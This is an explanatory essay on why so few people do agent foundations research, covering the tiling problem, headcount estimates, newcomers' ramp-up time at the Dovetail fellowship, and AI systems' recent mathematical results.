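# Selection effects in who can pursue agent foundations research

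## What agent foundations research is, and what a selection effect is

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what an agent is, how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and when anyone could justifiably trust a very capable one. An agent here is, roughly, anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and picks actions that serve its goals, which includes people and might include future AI systems. The work is part of AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose goals fit what people want of them. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the field, compared the hoped-for result to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and the Church–Turing thesis, which let them reason about what computers can and cannot do. The field is looking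 for a comparable mathematical account of agents but does not have one yet.

Very few people do this research, and it is not obvious why. Perhaps few have the ability, but a newcomer also needs spare time, money, acquaintances in the field and a tolerance for years without visible progress.

### The tiling problem

The tiling problem is to find the conditions under which an AI system that can rewrite its own code or build a successor will keep a property that makes it safe. Researchers call it tiling because the property should repeat from one version to the next as a tile repeats across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) formalizes the problem by dividing an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment *trusts* another if, given the opportunity to modify it in any of a stated set of ways, it does not prefer to do so. A set of properties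 *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties.

This test is easy to fail. Suppose an agent follows one of the standard decision theories and wants to deter attackers by threatening to retaliate. Once someone has attacked, retaliating would only make the agent worse off, so under that theory it would not retaliate. If it could rewrite itself beforehand into an agent that does, it would, so its way of deciding does not tile.

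Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff first stated the problem in formal logic in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, explained their argument in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A parent program builds a child program that acts only when it has found a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. The parent also reasons in T. By inspecting the child's code, it can establish that, whatever the child does, T contains a proof that the action is safe. But the parent also needs to establish that the action is in fact safe. It cannot do this by working out the child's actions one at a time, because a child whose every action the parent can foresee is no cleverer than the parent. So it needs a general rule that anything T proves safe is safe.

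Löb's theorem rules this out. Let □φ mean "T contains a proof of φ". The theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent in T to □L → φ (a standard construction supplies one). If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ, and it proves □L because it can verify its own proofs, so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ. If T also has the rule the parent wanted, □φ → φ, then it proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L, hence □L, hence φ. The argument works for any φ, so a system that accepts the rule for every sentence proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

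An obvious repair is to give the child a weaker system that the parent's system can show to be trustworthy. Each generation then reasons with a weaker system than the one before, and the strength runs out after finitely many generations. Soares describes cleverer repairs, including one in which trust never drops below a fixed level, but in his worked example the system ends up proving that standard set theory contradicts itself. He called these results technical victories and did not offer them as designs for a real agent.

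Stuart Armstrong noticed in the same year that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents who reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues start from this point. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. Their main theorem is that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof compares an action that forces some later choice with one that looks identical from outside but forces nothing. The forcing action is worth exactly as much as the other would be if the agent were going to make that later choice anyway. That value cannot exceed the value of the best available combination of a present action and a later choice. But the agent already expects to make the later choice in that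 combination by deciding in its ordinary way, so forcing it gains nothing.

The proof relies heavily on that expectation, which requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues list this among the proof's weaknesses and compare it to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. The proof also assumes that each self-modification changes only a single response. A follow-up paper, which Demski himself calls incremental in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), no longer treats self-modifications as a separate class with guaranteed effects, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

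Researchers hope that theorems like these will eventually become realistic enough to apply to people and machines. If a human is trusting an AI system, the tiling question becomes a version of the alignment problem. If the AI system is trusting the human, the question becomes when it would willingly let people correct it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues think significant practical advice is a long way off.

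Most of the early work on tiling came from MIRI, which was for years the main employer in agent foundations. Its researchers also produced logical induction (2016), a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims one has not had time to check, and *Embedded Agency* (2018), a long text on the confusions that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The *Agent Foundations* page of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the field publishes, still takes most of its list of open questions from *Embedded Agency*. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that public communication and policy were now its top priority, and that summer it parted ways with its agent foundations team, whose members went on as independent researchers. Others, such as Altair, were already independent. He had worked on his own since 2022 and now leads Dovetail, a small research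 group with a grant from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A 2025 survey of alignment research, Shallow Review's *Theory* section, lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under tiling.

### How the work differs from experiments on AI models

Far more people in alignment do empirical work than agent foundations. They run experiments on existing AI models, such as looking inside a model to see how it represents something or testing whether it will deceive its users. *Agent foundations* (2025) describes how Altair works instead. He reads mathematics books, paces, and tries to formulate and prove theorems, and he has never thought that his next step should be an experiment. Being asked about experiments feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He explains that the powerful agents he studies do not exist yet, would be too dangerous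 to build just to observe, and do not show up in current models.

Agent foundations research is also slower. An experiment on an existing model can give an answer in days or weeks, but Altair expects even incremental results in agent foundations to take years. His 2023 agenda compares the pace to that of a doctoral programme, with little to show after one year and perhaps after two, enough for a paper by the end of the third, and a substantial body of results after six. Work on tiling has been slower still. Dai proposed updateless decision theory sixteen years before the 2025 paper, which as far as Demski and colleagues know contains the first published tiling theorem for that theory.

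The two kinds of work differ most in how they can be checked. Anyone with enough mathematics can go through a proof line by line, but no proof can settle whether the definitions capture what matters about real agents. For instance, before their main theorem, Demski and colleagues prove a simpler one, which they reject as unsatisfying. The simpler theorem is valid, but the agent in it trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Rejecting a theorem for this reason takes judgement, and only the few people who know the problem are able to do it. Those people don't share a settled framework. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* page describes the field as having no agreed set of concepts, theories or methods, and Altair adds in *About this wiki* that there are very few statements about the field that most researchers would accept unmodified.

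A self-described outsider to AI safety, commenting under Altair's 2025 essay, thought the lack of experiments was fatal to agent foundations, because experiments are how one finds out whether mathematics describes anything real. The outsider argued that if a theory of agency applies to humans and present-day models, researchers can test it on them, and if it applies to neither, there is little reason to believe it about the first powerful systems. Altair's essay answers this only in part. He holds that current models are the wrong thing to look at and that decades of living among people have given him all the data about agents he needs, but that experience is not a test. Another commenter listed ideas that began in thought, including Galileo's relativity and Turing's machines. The outsider replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists later looked very hard for their flaws in experiments.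 This seems too strong as an argument against doing theory at all, since somebody has to have the idea first. It does mean that confirmation, if it comes, can come long after the work, and researchers need an income in the meantime.

### Selection effects

The same commenter accused theorists of falling for a selection effect. People hear about the pure mathematics that later proved useful but never about the much larger amount that didn't, so mathematics looks like a better guide to the world than it is. In general, a selection effect is a pattern in a group that comes from who got in or stayed, rather than from anything the group did to its members. Suppose a survey found that most agent foundations researchers had savings when they started. The likely explanation would be that people without savings could not start or could not continue.

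A field can be small for several reasons that a count of its researchers can't distinguish. Suppose a hundred mathematics graduates are able to do the work, and five years later ten are doing it. Perhaps the other ninety never began because they could not go a year without pay, in which case stipends for beginners would help. Or perhaps all hundred began, but ninety had to stop when funders saw no results and declined to renew their grants. Stipends for beginners would then only lead more people to the same outcome, and the field would need longer grants or funders better able to judge unfinished theory. Or perhaps all hundred learned the field properly, and ninety left for policy work because they came to think its theorems would arrive too late to matter. Money would not bring them back. If they are wrong, they should be given a better argument, and if they are right, there is nothing to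 remedy.

In actual careers these are mixed together. MIRI said it changed its priorities because it had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time. The employer had changed its mind, but Abram Demski, who still thought the work worth doing, lost his job as a result, as he describes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Conversely, someone whose grant is running out may find it easier to decide that the research was never promising, so the reasons people give for leaving are not conclusive. People who never entered the field mostly leave no record, so they are the hardest group to study and are easily forgotten.

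Changes of mind also affect which views are common among the remaining researchers. If sceptics leave, those who stay will largely agree that the field matters, however good or bad the case for it is, so their agreement is weak evidence that it does.

### What stands between a newcomer and the work

The filters, meaning the conditions that some would-be researchers meet and others do not, come in a rough order, starting with preparation. When Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships, it wanted people ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics and required no other knowledge, because "No one is an expert in agent foundations". The group had met undergraduates at that level, but they were invariably enthusiasts who had gone well beyond their courses. Long preparation is therefore relevant, since much of the job consists of studying hard mathematics unprompted. A degree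 is not essential. Dovetail lists Altair, a former MIRI fellow, as a two-time college dropout. But preparation takes time, which an enthusiastic person with a full-time job and two children may not have. Some of that time also goes on things that have little to do with mathematical talent. Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, a study guide, warns that the field is highly fragmented and that newcomers will have to piece it together from scattered work, and Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) mentions many tiling results that nobody has published.

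The next filter is money. A grant can be some evidence of ability, because the applicant has persuaded at least one funder, but savings are almost no evidence of it. Even a grant is a noisy signal. Demski had been publishing for years when he lost his job, and a month later he had not yet secured funding, though he did obtain it for 2025 and 2026. Money can also distort comparisons among current researchers, because someone without savings has to impress a funder early, while someone with savings can continue for years without doing so. Researchers with savings might therefore look weaker on average, even if savings and talent are unrelated in the general population. Looking only at current researchers will not show whether this filter selects for ability.

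Contacts matter because people learn so much of the subject through conversation. Dovetail found its research problems hard to describe concisely, suggested that applicants read some of its work and then talk to the group, and planned two to five meetings a week because fully explaining a problem takes so long. After weeks of this, a researcher knows things about a newcomer that no application form would reveal, and the researcher's recommendation deserves weight. But researchers can't recommend someone they have never met, so a gifted student in a city with no one working on alignment gets no assessment.

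Visible results come last. They plainly have some connection with ability, and Altair applies the test to himself, saying that if you cannot eventually convince other people that you understand a concept, you may be wrong about it even if you no longer feel confused. The difficulty is that convincing them may take years. One reader of his 2023 agenda asked what his feedback loops were and whether the field could do better than waiting a few years. Another worried that pressure for speed and legibility would make people "do science under the streetlight", on the problems where progress is easy to see, and pointed out that Einstein was already puzzling over light at sixteen and had nothing to publish on it for about ten years. Secrecy adds to the problem. Demski came away from MIRI somewhat burned out on highly secretive research, which he thought went more slowly because it lacked outside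 feedback. Secretive researchers also have less to show funders. After two years, a strong researcher and a weak one working on the same hard problem may both have nothing to show, and a funder who drops them both cannot tell which one was worth funding.

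## How many people do this work, and who they are

### Counting by organization

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 more on policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each work half the week count as one FTE. McAleese looked for AI safety organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published research. He describes each final number as an intuitive guess. The technical list has 70 organizations, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs between them. An earlier version gave 620 because it counted one organization twice.

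Four of the 70 organizations are labeled "agent foundations". Dovetail has 5 FTEs; CORAL, the group around the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, has 2; and Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake's organization, has 1. McAleese lists 10 for MIRI's agent foundations work but marks it as closed in 2024 and leaves it out of the active total. (MIRI still operates, and his non-technical table lists 5 people there for advocacy.) The other three organizations have 8 of the 604 FTEs, or about 1.3%. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models, has 122 in the same technical table, about fifteen times as many.

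The stricter figure of 8 FTEs seems the better reading of the table. It leaves out the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that McAleese lists with 4 FTEs under "theoretical AI safety research". ARC's researchers do mathematics, but they are trying to explain how a trained neural network will behave on inputs nobody has tried, and they do not study agents as such. One could argue for including them, which would bring the total to 12, or 2.0%.

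Each of these small numbers is uncertain. McAleese gives 4 FTEs for ARC, but its website listed five full-time researchers and four collaborators in January 2026. He gives 10 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there told him that about 18 would be right. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. An error of two or three people hardly matters in a total of 604, but it changes a total of 8 by about a third.

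McAleese's treatment of MIRI causes a bigger error. By his figures, the four agent foundations organizations had 18 FTEs until 2024 and 8 afterwards, a fall of more than half, while technical AI safety as a whole grew by about 21% a year. But MIRI's former researchers continued independently, and Demski, for one, is missing from the table. The table does include two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but McAleese was looking for organizations, and that kind of search easily misses someone living on a grant. One critic told him that he had really counted the people who work at AI safety organizations, and he agreed.

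The figure of 18 is also rough. McAleese assigns each organization its present size for every year since its founding, so Dovetail has 5 people from 2022 onwards and MIRI has 10 from 2000 onwards. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this sort of research then, while the model had about 50. McAleese agreed that his number was too high and attributed the error to the fixed sizes.

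Another commenter thought today's total was too low by 50 to 100%. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that same year was over 100. If each revision finds people who had been there all along, the newest count is presumably missing some too. McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed his model. The older model assumed that every organization started with one person and grew. The change in the model accounts for some of the rise, so the commenter's correction is probably too large, though the direction seems right. If technical AI safety has 900 to 1,200 people, the 8 people counted in agent foundations would be less than 1%. But the search probably missed proportionally more people in agent foundations, where so many work alone, so the true share could well be higher than 1.3%.

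Estimates also depend on who is counted. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton (2023) used three estimates. A database of organizations gave an average of 196 technical FTEs, McAleese's 2022 list gave 267, and an older estimate that included relevant work at universities gave 580, with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848. Hilton combined them and reported about 400 people, including those working on governance, with an interval from 200 to 1,000. He left out anyone who was still learning the field and not yet working directly on the problem. That rule would barely affect a count of engineers at a large laboratory, but it could exclude a large share of the people in agent foundations, where learning takes so long.

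### Counting by name

The field is small enough to count person by person. The most useful list is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest edition of a yearly survey that divides the field into research agendas, names some of the people behind each, and gives rough estimates of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for some. It gives 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that learn, compared with McAleese's figure of 2 for CORAL. It gives "1–10" for tiling, for natural abstractions (the theory of whether different minds will arrive at the same concepts), and for each of two entries on corrigibility (the study of AI systems that would let people correct them or shut them down). For agent foundations itself, it lists eight names but gives no FTE estimate.

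Those bands add up to anywhere from 7 to 43, a range too wide to be much help. They also overlap, since Demski is listed under both agent foundations and tiling, and John Wentworth under both natural abstractions and corrigibility. The true number may also not be near the middle of a band. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) originally gave Dovetail 1–10 full-time equivalents (FTEs), but changed this to 2 after Alex Altair, who leads the group, commented that it averaged 2 over the year. The same comment brought the list of names to five, so five people made up two FTEs in 2024. McAleese's figure of 5 for the same group a year later may count people rather than FTEs.

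The list below uses names instead, and counts each person once. Its narrow part includes the people Arb Research names under agent foundations, tiling or the learning-theoretic agenda, and also Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, whose work on concepts and agency is close to the centre of the subject. It also includes Leake, to cover McAleese's Orthogonal row, and Cole Wyeth. Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the ten outputs that Arb Research lists under agent foundations but is missing from its names, which is a reason to treat such lists with caution.

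| Group | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | Alex Altair, Alfred Harwood, José Pedro Faustino, Dalcy Ku, Daniel C | 5 |
| Formerly at MIRI | Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat | 2 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy, Diffractor, Gergely Szücs | 3 |
| Wentworth and Lorell | John Wentworth, David Lorell | 2 |
| Others | Thane Ruthenis, Cole Wyeth, Tamsin Leake | 3 |
| **Narrow total** | | **15** |
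| Corrigibility theory | Michael K. Cohen, Max Harms, Elliott Thornley, Ram Potham, Jeremy Gillen | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | Paul Colognese, Fernando Rosas | 2 |
| High-actuation spaces | Sahil K, Matt Farr, Aditya Arpitha Prasad, Chris Pang, Aditya Adiga, Jayson Amati, Steve Petersen, T J | 8 |
| One or two listed outputs each | Marcus Hutter, Sven Neth, James Payor, Beren Millidge, Brittany Gelb, Marcus Ogren, Scott Garrabrant | 7 |
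| **Broad total** | | **37** |

The broad part adds people who work on neighbouring theory, or who have only one or two outputs in the survey's theory section and may spend most of their time on something else. Most of the academics are in this part. "High-actuation spaces" is an attempt to describe an AI system's goals without reference to the kind of hardware or computation it runs on, and some would not call it agent foundations. Including ARC's five full-time researchers, the broad total is 42. Adding the 8 full-time equivalents that McAleese attributes to Vincent Conitzer's group, which works on game theory for AI systems, brings it to 50.

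The field had between 8 and 15 people in 2025 on a narrow definition, and roughly 35 to 50 on a broad one. These are headcounts, and the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) must be lower. If Dovetail's five people still amounted to two FTEs and everyone else in the narrow group worked full time, 15 people would come to 12 FTEs. Even 50 people would be only about 8% of McAleese's total.

Some people are certainly missing. Arb Research says it tries to include early and illegible work (work that outsiders find hard to judge) but mostly fails, and ends up with problems one can already write a paper about. The 2024 edition removed agendas with no public output that year from its main list and left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. Those rules are reasonable for a guide to current work, but they can easily exclude people in a subject where results take years. One commenter on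 the 2024 edition was working on foundational game theory without funding and asked to be included. Nobody knows how many others in that position didn't write in.

The field is small, but it may be large enough. When readers asked McAleese what to compare AI safety with, he named the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 full-time equivalents, and the discovery of the law of universal gravitation, which took one. He thought a few thousand good people might be enough for AI safety as a whole. Agent foundations is closer to the gravitation case, if Altair is right that it is looking for something like the *Principia*. But Newton is an example because he succeeded. To estimate how many people such a problem needs, we would also have to count those who worked on motion before him without success.

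### Training, country, age and gender

The lists give only a name and a topic for most of the fifteen. McAleese's table describes organizations, and Arb Research's entries have no biographical details. Some names, such as Daniel C and Diffractor, are incomplete or pseudonymous, so an outsider would struggle to look them up.

Dovetail is the exception, because its website has a short biography of each member. As of May 2025, one of the five had a doctorate: Harwood, who studied natural sciences and then wrote a thesis at University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. Three were students. Faustino was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo, Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard, and Daniel C was a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. Altair has no degree. Where the members studied is a poor guide to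 where they are from. The page gives no ages, but having three students among five members suggests a young group.

Four of the five had been through some kind of programme before they joined. Besides his MIRI fellowship, Altair had taken part in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, and had been a research lead at AI Safety Camp, where people work on projects in teams. Harwood became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. Faustino first heard of AI safety at Condor Camp, which is for Brazilian students, and later won a grant to study deep learning. Ku had been an Atlas Fellow in 2023. Dovetail's membership can't show whether such programmes produce agent foundations researchers, because the programmes also select their participants, and a group leader who has spent time in them will meet other people who have. Dovetail also takes on beginners,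 so its members are probably younger and less experienced than the rest of the fifteen.

Gender is even harder to establish. None of these sources records it, and guessing from first names would be unreliable, particularly where people use initials or pseudonyms. A general survey of AI safety researchers wouldn't settle the question either. Even if all of McAleese's 604 answered, only eight would be in agent foundations, and one person would change any percentage by more than twelve points. With 15 people, one person would still change it by almost seven points. With so few people, it would make more sense to ask each one individually, but the answers would describe those people and provide very little evidence about who else might have joined them.

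### Entrants and length of stay

A headcount is a snapshot, and two quantities lie behind it: how many people enter the field each year, and how long they stay. If both are roughly constant, then

size of the field = entrants per year × average stay in years.

A field's average size is the number of people who enter each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If four people enter a hypothetical field every January and each leaves after exactly two years, the field always contains the four who just arrived and the four who arrived the year before, or eight people. The average size is the same if some leave after six months and others stay for five years, as long as the average stay is two years. Over ten years, forty people contribute eighty person-years of work, or an average of eight people at any one time. Operations researchers call this Little's law and use it to calculate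 the length of queues.

A field of eight people could have one person join each year and stay for eight years, or eight people join each year and leave after one. The first field has experienced researchers and hardly any newcomers, and a scheme to attract more people could double its size. The same scheme would help the second field very little in the long run, because the new people would leave as well.

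The difference is larger when newcomers need time before they can contribute. Suppose that in the field with four entrants a year and two-year stays, people spend their whole first year learning. Only four of the eight people present are then doing useful research. If a funder brought in two more entrants a year, the field would grow to twelve people, six of them doing useful research. If the funder instead helped everyone stay a third year, the field would also grow to twelve, but eight would be doing useful research. A headcount would not distinguish the two cases. These numbers are invented, and the advantage of longer stays would be smaller if learning took only three months.

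Additional entrants may not stay as long as the usual ones. If a new stipend brings in four more people a year and they leave after six months on average, it adds two people to the field rather than eight. The formula also describes a steady state, which a sudden loss upsets. If all eight people in the invented field left at once, normal recruitment would take two years to bring it back to eight. A count taken during those two years would be lower than the usual entry and departure rates imply, as would any count of agent foundations taken soon after MIRI closed its team.

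The counts give the size of the field, but not how many people enter each year or how long they stay. McAleese's figures for past years cannot show how many people entered, because he gave each organization a constant size. Both editions of the shallow review name the same five people at Dovetail, but they may not all have stayed. The 2024 edition started from the previous year's list, and if later editions did the same, a name could remain after the person had left. In a field of fifteen people, an average stay of five years would mean three entrants a year, while an average stay of one year would mean fifteen. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how long people take to become useful and how soon they leave.

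## How long it takes before a newcomer produces results

Ramp-up time is the time from starting to study a field to producing a first useful result in it. Nobody has measured it for agent foundations. The evidence is a frank account of one small fellowship by its leader, a few of his estimates, and other researchers' opinions. It suggests that someone who already knows the mathematics needs six weeks to three months to understand the problems, then a few more months to several years to get a result.

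### What there is to learn

A newcomer mostly needs graduate-level mathematics. An agent is a system that changes over time, is uncertain about its surroundings and takes in information about them, so Dovetail's 2025 advertisement includes dynamical systems, probability and information theory. It also lists measure theory (the rigorous basis of probability), ergodic theory (the long-run behaviour of changing systems) and algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

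Nobody needs all of this before starting. Dovetail asked for "mathematical maturity", which in practice means being able to learn a new area from a textbook and notice when a proof has a gap. Students usually reach this level during an undergraduate degree or in the year or two after it. Altair reached it without a degree. In 2024, after about two years of independent research, he placed himself at the level of a second-year graduate student, and in early 2025 he was still teaching himself the graduate curriculum.

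Newcomers then have to learn the field's own concepts, which no textbook brings together. Dovetail's first fellows met to read Wentworth's posts on natural latents (part of his work on natural abstractions), a paper on factored space models, and a book on singular learning theory, which studies how certain statistical models learn. Altair led an earlier project at AI Safety Camp on whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. The participants needed about six weeks to learn all the parts of that single problem.

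Hardest of all is learning to state a problem that has no agreed form. Dovetail calls nearly all its ideas "pre-mathematical", because the work begins with finding a formalism to put them in. Its suggested projects vary in how much of this the newcomer would have to do. One is to extend a theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about a controller that can observe a system before acting on it. If entropy measures how uncertain the system's state is, the theorem states that

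reduction in entropy with observation ≤ greatest reduction without observation + I,

where I is the information, in bits, that the controller's choice of action carries about the system's initial state. Each bit learned allows at most one extra bit of reduction. Dovetail wanted someone to extend this to a controller that acts several times, or to replace entropy with utility, a measure of how much someone values an outcome.

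The version with several steps is nearly a ready-made question. The version with utility takes more thought, because an outcome can be certain without being valuable. A thermostat that holds a bedroom at exactly 60 °C removes all uncertainty about the temperature but makes the room too hot to sleep in. Another suggested project was to make progress on formalizing the fragility of value, the idea that a powerful agent whose goals are slightly wrong could produce a worthless future. Before proving anything about that, a newcomer has to decide what makes one goal slightly different from another, and there is no list of acceptable answers.

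Wentworth's work on abstraction began with examples and a rough story, in which a good abstraction throws away information about a thing but keeps what is relevant far away from it. He has described spending most of his effort finding a definition that fitted all the examples and made the story provable. He thinks that where no right definition exists, the concepts were usually confused to begin with. One reader of his advice warned that people fall in love with a neat definition and stop seeing what it leaves out. A beginner can only discover such gaps by trying the definition on many cases, which takes time however good the beginner's mathematics is.

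### The Dovetail fellowship

Altair documented one attempt to train newcomers from start to finish. In the first Dovetail fellowship, over the winter of 2024–25, he worked with four people for three months. Of fourteen applicants, he interviewed four and accepted three, and he added someone who had stayed on from his AI Safety Camp project. He turned down applicants whose mathematics was too weak, who clearly weren't there for agent foundations, or who were too advanced for him to help. The fellows were therefore probably better prepared and quicker than most newcomers.

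The four worked about 1,000 paid hours in total, or 250 each, which is roughly six weeks of full-time work. They wrote four explainers (expositions of other people's results), two posts with original results that Altair called small, and two posts on ideas that nobody had yet formalized. They published no papers because Altair didn't think the group had any results yet, so he evidently did not count the two small ones.

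Some of the delay came from how he ran the fellowship. He encouraged the explainers because writing one shows people where their understanding stops, but he conceded that a good one takes a long time to write and arguably takes time away from research. He also let the four fellows choose their own projects. Each chose a different one, and he couldn't keep up with them all, which made him less useful as a guide. In retrospect, he thought some would have been equally happy on a shared project.

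Altair concluded that getting people up to speed still takes about three months, whereas the 2025 advertisement gives about six weeks. The figures are closer than they look, partly because the first fellows' three months came to only about six full-time weeks. The advertisement's six weeks also covers only the time people need to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, and Dovetail adds that results seem to take longer than ten weeks.

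A longer position gives a newcomer a much larger share of the time for research. If a newcomer spends six weeks learning, a ten-week fellowship leaves four weeks for research, or 40% of the time, while a year leaves 46 weeks, or almost 90%. Dovetail offers to extend some of its ten-week fellowships to a year, and Altair extended the first one by four months because he thought results were much more likely in the added months.

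Short empirical projects often end in a paper. Altair had seen this at AI Safety Camp and at PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In three months a team can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run an experiment and analyse the data, and it may have a coherent paper even if the hypothesis fails. A team that spends three months looking for the right definition without finding it rarely has one. Altair said papers can also come quickly when a leader, such as a professor with a running laboratory, has enough research under way to give out small pieces of it. He also thought his own skill was partly responsible for the delay, since he could think of people who had needed only three months to get the kind of results he wanted. So the subject does not fully explain the delay, though he didn't say who these people were or how much they knew beforehand.

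His own progress was slower still. After three years of research, he wrote that he had not produced a result, although in his 2023 agenda he had expected to have enough for a paper around then. He gave this as evidence against his mathematical ability, not as a typical figure, and he had spent part of the three years leading other people.

Santiago Cifuentes, a later fellow, was much faster. He joined in November 2025, and Dovetail scheduled his talk for 31 January 2026. He started from a recent theorem that an agent able to achieve a wide enough set of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. He extended it to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. An announced talk is weaker evidence than a paper that others have checked, but he did have a statement to prove within three months, presumably because someone else had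 already chosen the definitions. He also hoped to find a more general definition of a world model, which is slower work. Another fellow in the same round gave an introduction to computational mechanics, much like the previous year's explainers.

### The physics-postdoc claim

Wentworth (2024) argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that nothing, including a short programme, can replace years of technical study as preparation for work on the core problems of alignment. He came to this view after trying, to some extent, to train people himself. In his experience, the intelligence and technical knowledge needed to make any headway on these problems is "roughly 'physics postdoc'". He wrote that physicists who understand the hard parts can usually see somewhere to start, while a typical science undergraduate cannot and turns to something easier. He did not think doctorates in most other technical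 fields, including machine learning, give comparable general skill.

Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, and he says that the level matters, not the certificate. He mentions that someone compared his list of what he had studied to a home-made doctorate. His case therefore supports the part of his claim about years of study. It would count against a requirement for credentials, but he doesn't propose one. Altair's case also fits, since he had studied for years without yet getting a result.

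Dovetail's first fellows are a better test of Wentworth's view. They included students such as Dalcy Ku and Daniel C, and the fellowship produced small original results although no one in it, except perhaps Alfred Harwood, was at postdoctoral level in physics. Wentworth could reply that small results are not progress on the hard parts. Researchers disagree about which parts are hard and what counts as progress on them, so it is difficult to say what a student would have to prove to refute him.

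His main evidence has its own selection effect. He cites attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as people who could see ways to tackle the problems. But physicists who looked at alignment and saw no way to make progress had little reason to attend. Nobody has run a fair test, which would recruit physicists and strong students from other fields, give both groups the same two years, and compare them.

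One LessWrong reviewer accused Wentworth of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS participants, and read most of the essay as a complaint that other researchers don't share his taste for physics-like approaches. Another found it insightful but thought people with well-developed curiosity and taste could do great alignment work without aiming directly at the central problem. The weaker claim, that general technical skill takes years to build and a ten-week fellowship can't supply it, is much easier to accept. Dovetail already assumes this in its entry requirements.

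### What other fields share, and what they don't

Long training is normal in old subjects. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, explained why it might also keep getting longer. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, but narrower specialists can do less alone, so they rely more on teams.

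Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in one of those journals rose, as did the number of references in single-author articles and the number of coauthors. Greater competition for space in the journals could also have raised the age, but the three changes together are what one would expect from a growing burden of knowledge.

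Jones's mechanism explains well why a newcomer to agent foundations needs years of mathematics, though probability theory or mathematical physics would require about as many. It does not explain the further months and years before the newcomer produces results. Agent foundations has few results of its own to learn, so if accumulated knowledge were the only obstacle, the field should be one of the quickest to enter. Newcomers also cannot shorten the wait by specializing as Jones describes, because the field lacks the settled subproblems that specialists would need to divide among themselves.

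People make slow progress in agent foundations partly because it has no textbook, so they have to do a lot of searching. For example, Altair and Harwood wanted someone to write an explainer of Brudno's theorem, which connects the entropy of a dynamical system with how hard its paths are to describe. About eighteen months after the first fellowship was advertised, a reader asked where to find the original paper in English. The reader had found the Russian original and an English paper of less than two pages, and Altair replied that his group had also found only the short one. The reader then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate the Russian, and posted the translation after a casual check.

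More explainers would remove this kind of delay. They would help less with choosing definitions, because a textbook can only teach that once the field has agreed on some good ones.

### Whether AI systems shorten the preparation

AI systems can now do much of the proving. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions using their AI models. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Timothy Gowers described testing the model on a combinatorics problem about how many different sums can be formed by adding two members of a set of k integers. Melvyn Nathanson had shown that sets of integers below 2ᵏ can produce every possible number of different sums, and asked whether a smaller range would do. The model took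 17 minutes to find a construction in which the range grows only as the square of k, which is the best possible rate.

Gowers then gave the model a harder version, with sums of more than two members, for which the MIT student Isaac Rajagopal had proved a bound exponential in k. The model reduced this to a polynomial bound in several steps. Rajagopal wrote that he would have been very proud to find the key idea after a week or two. Gowers, who contributed no mathematics, thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

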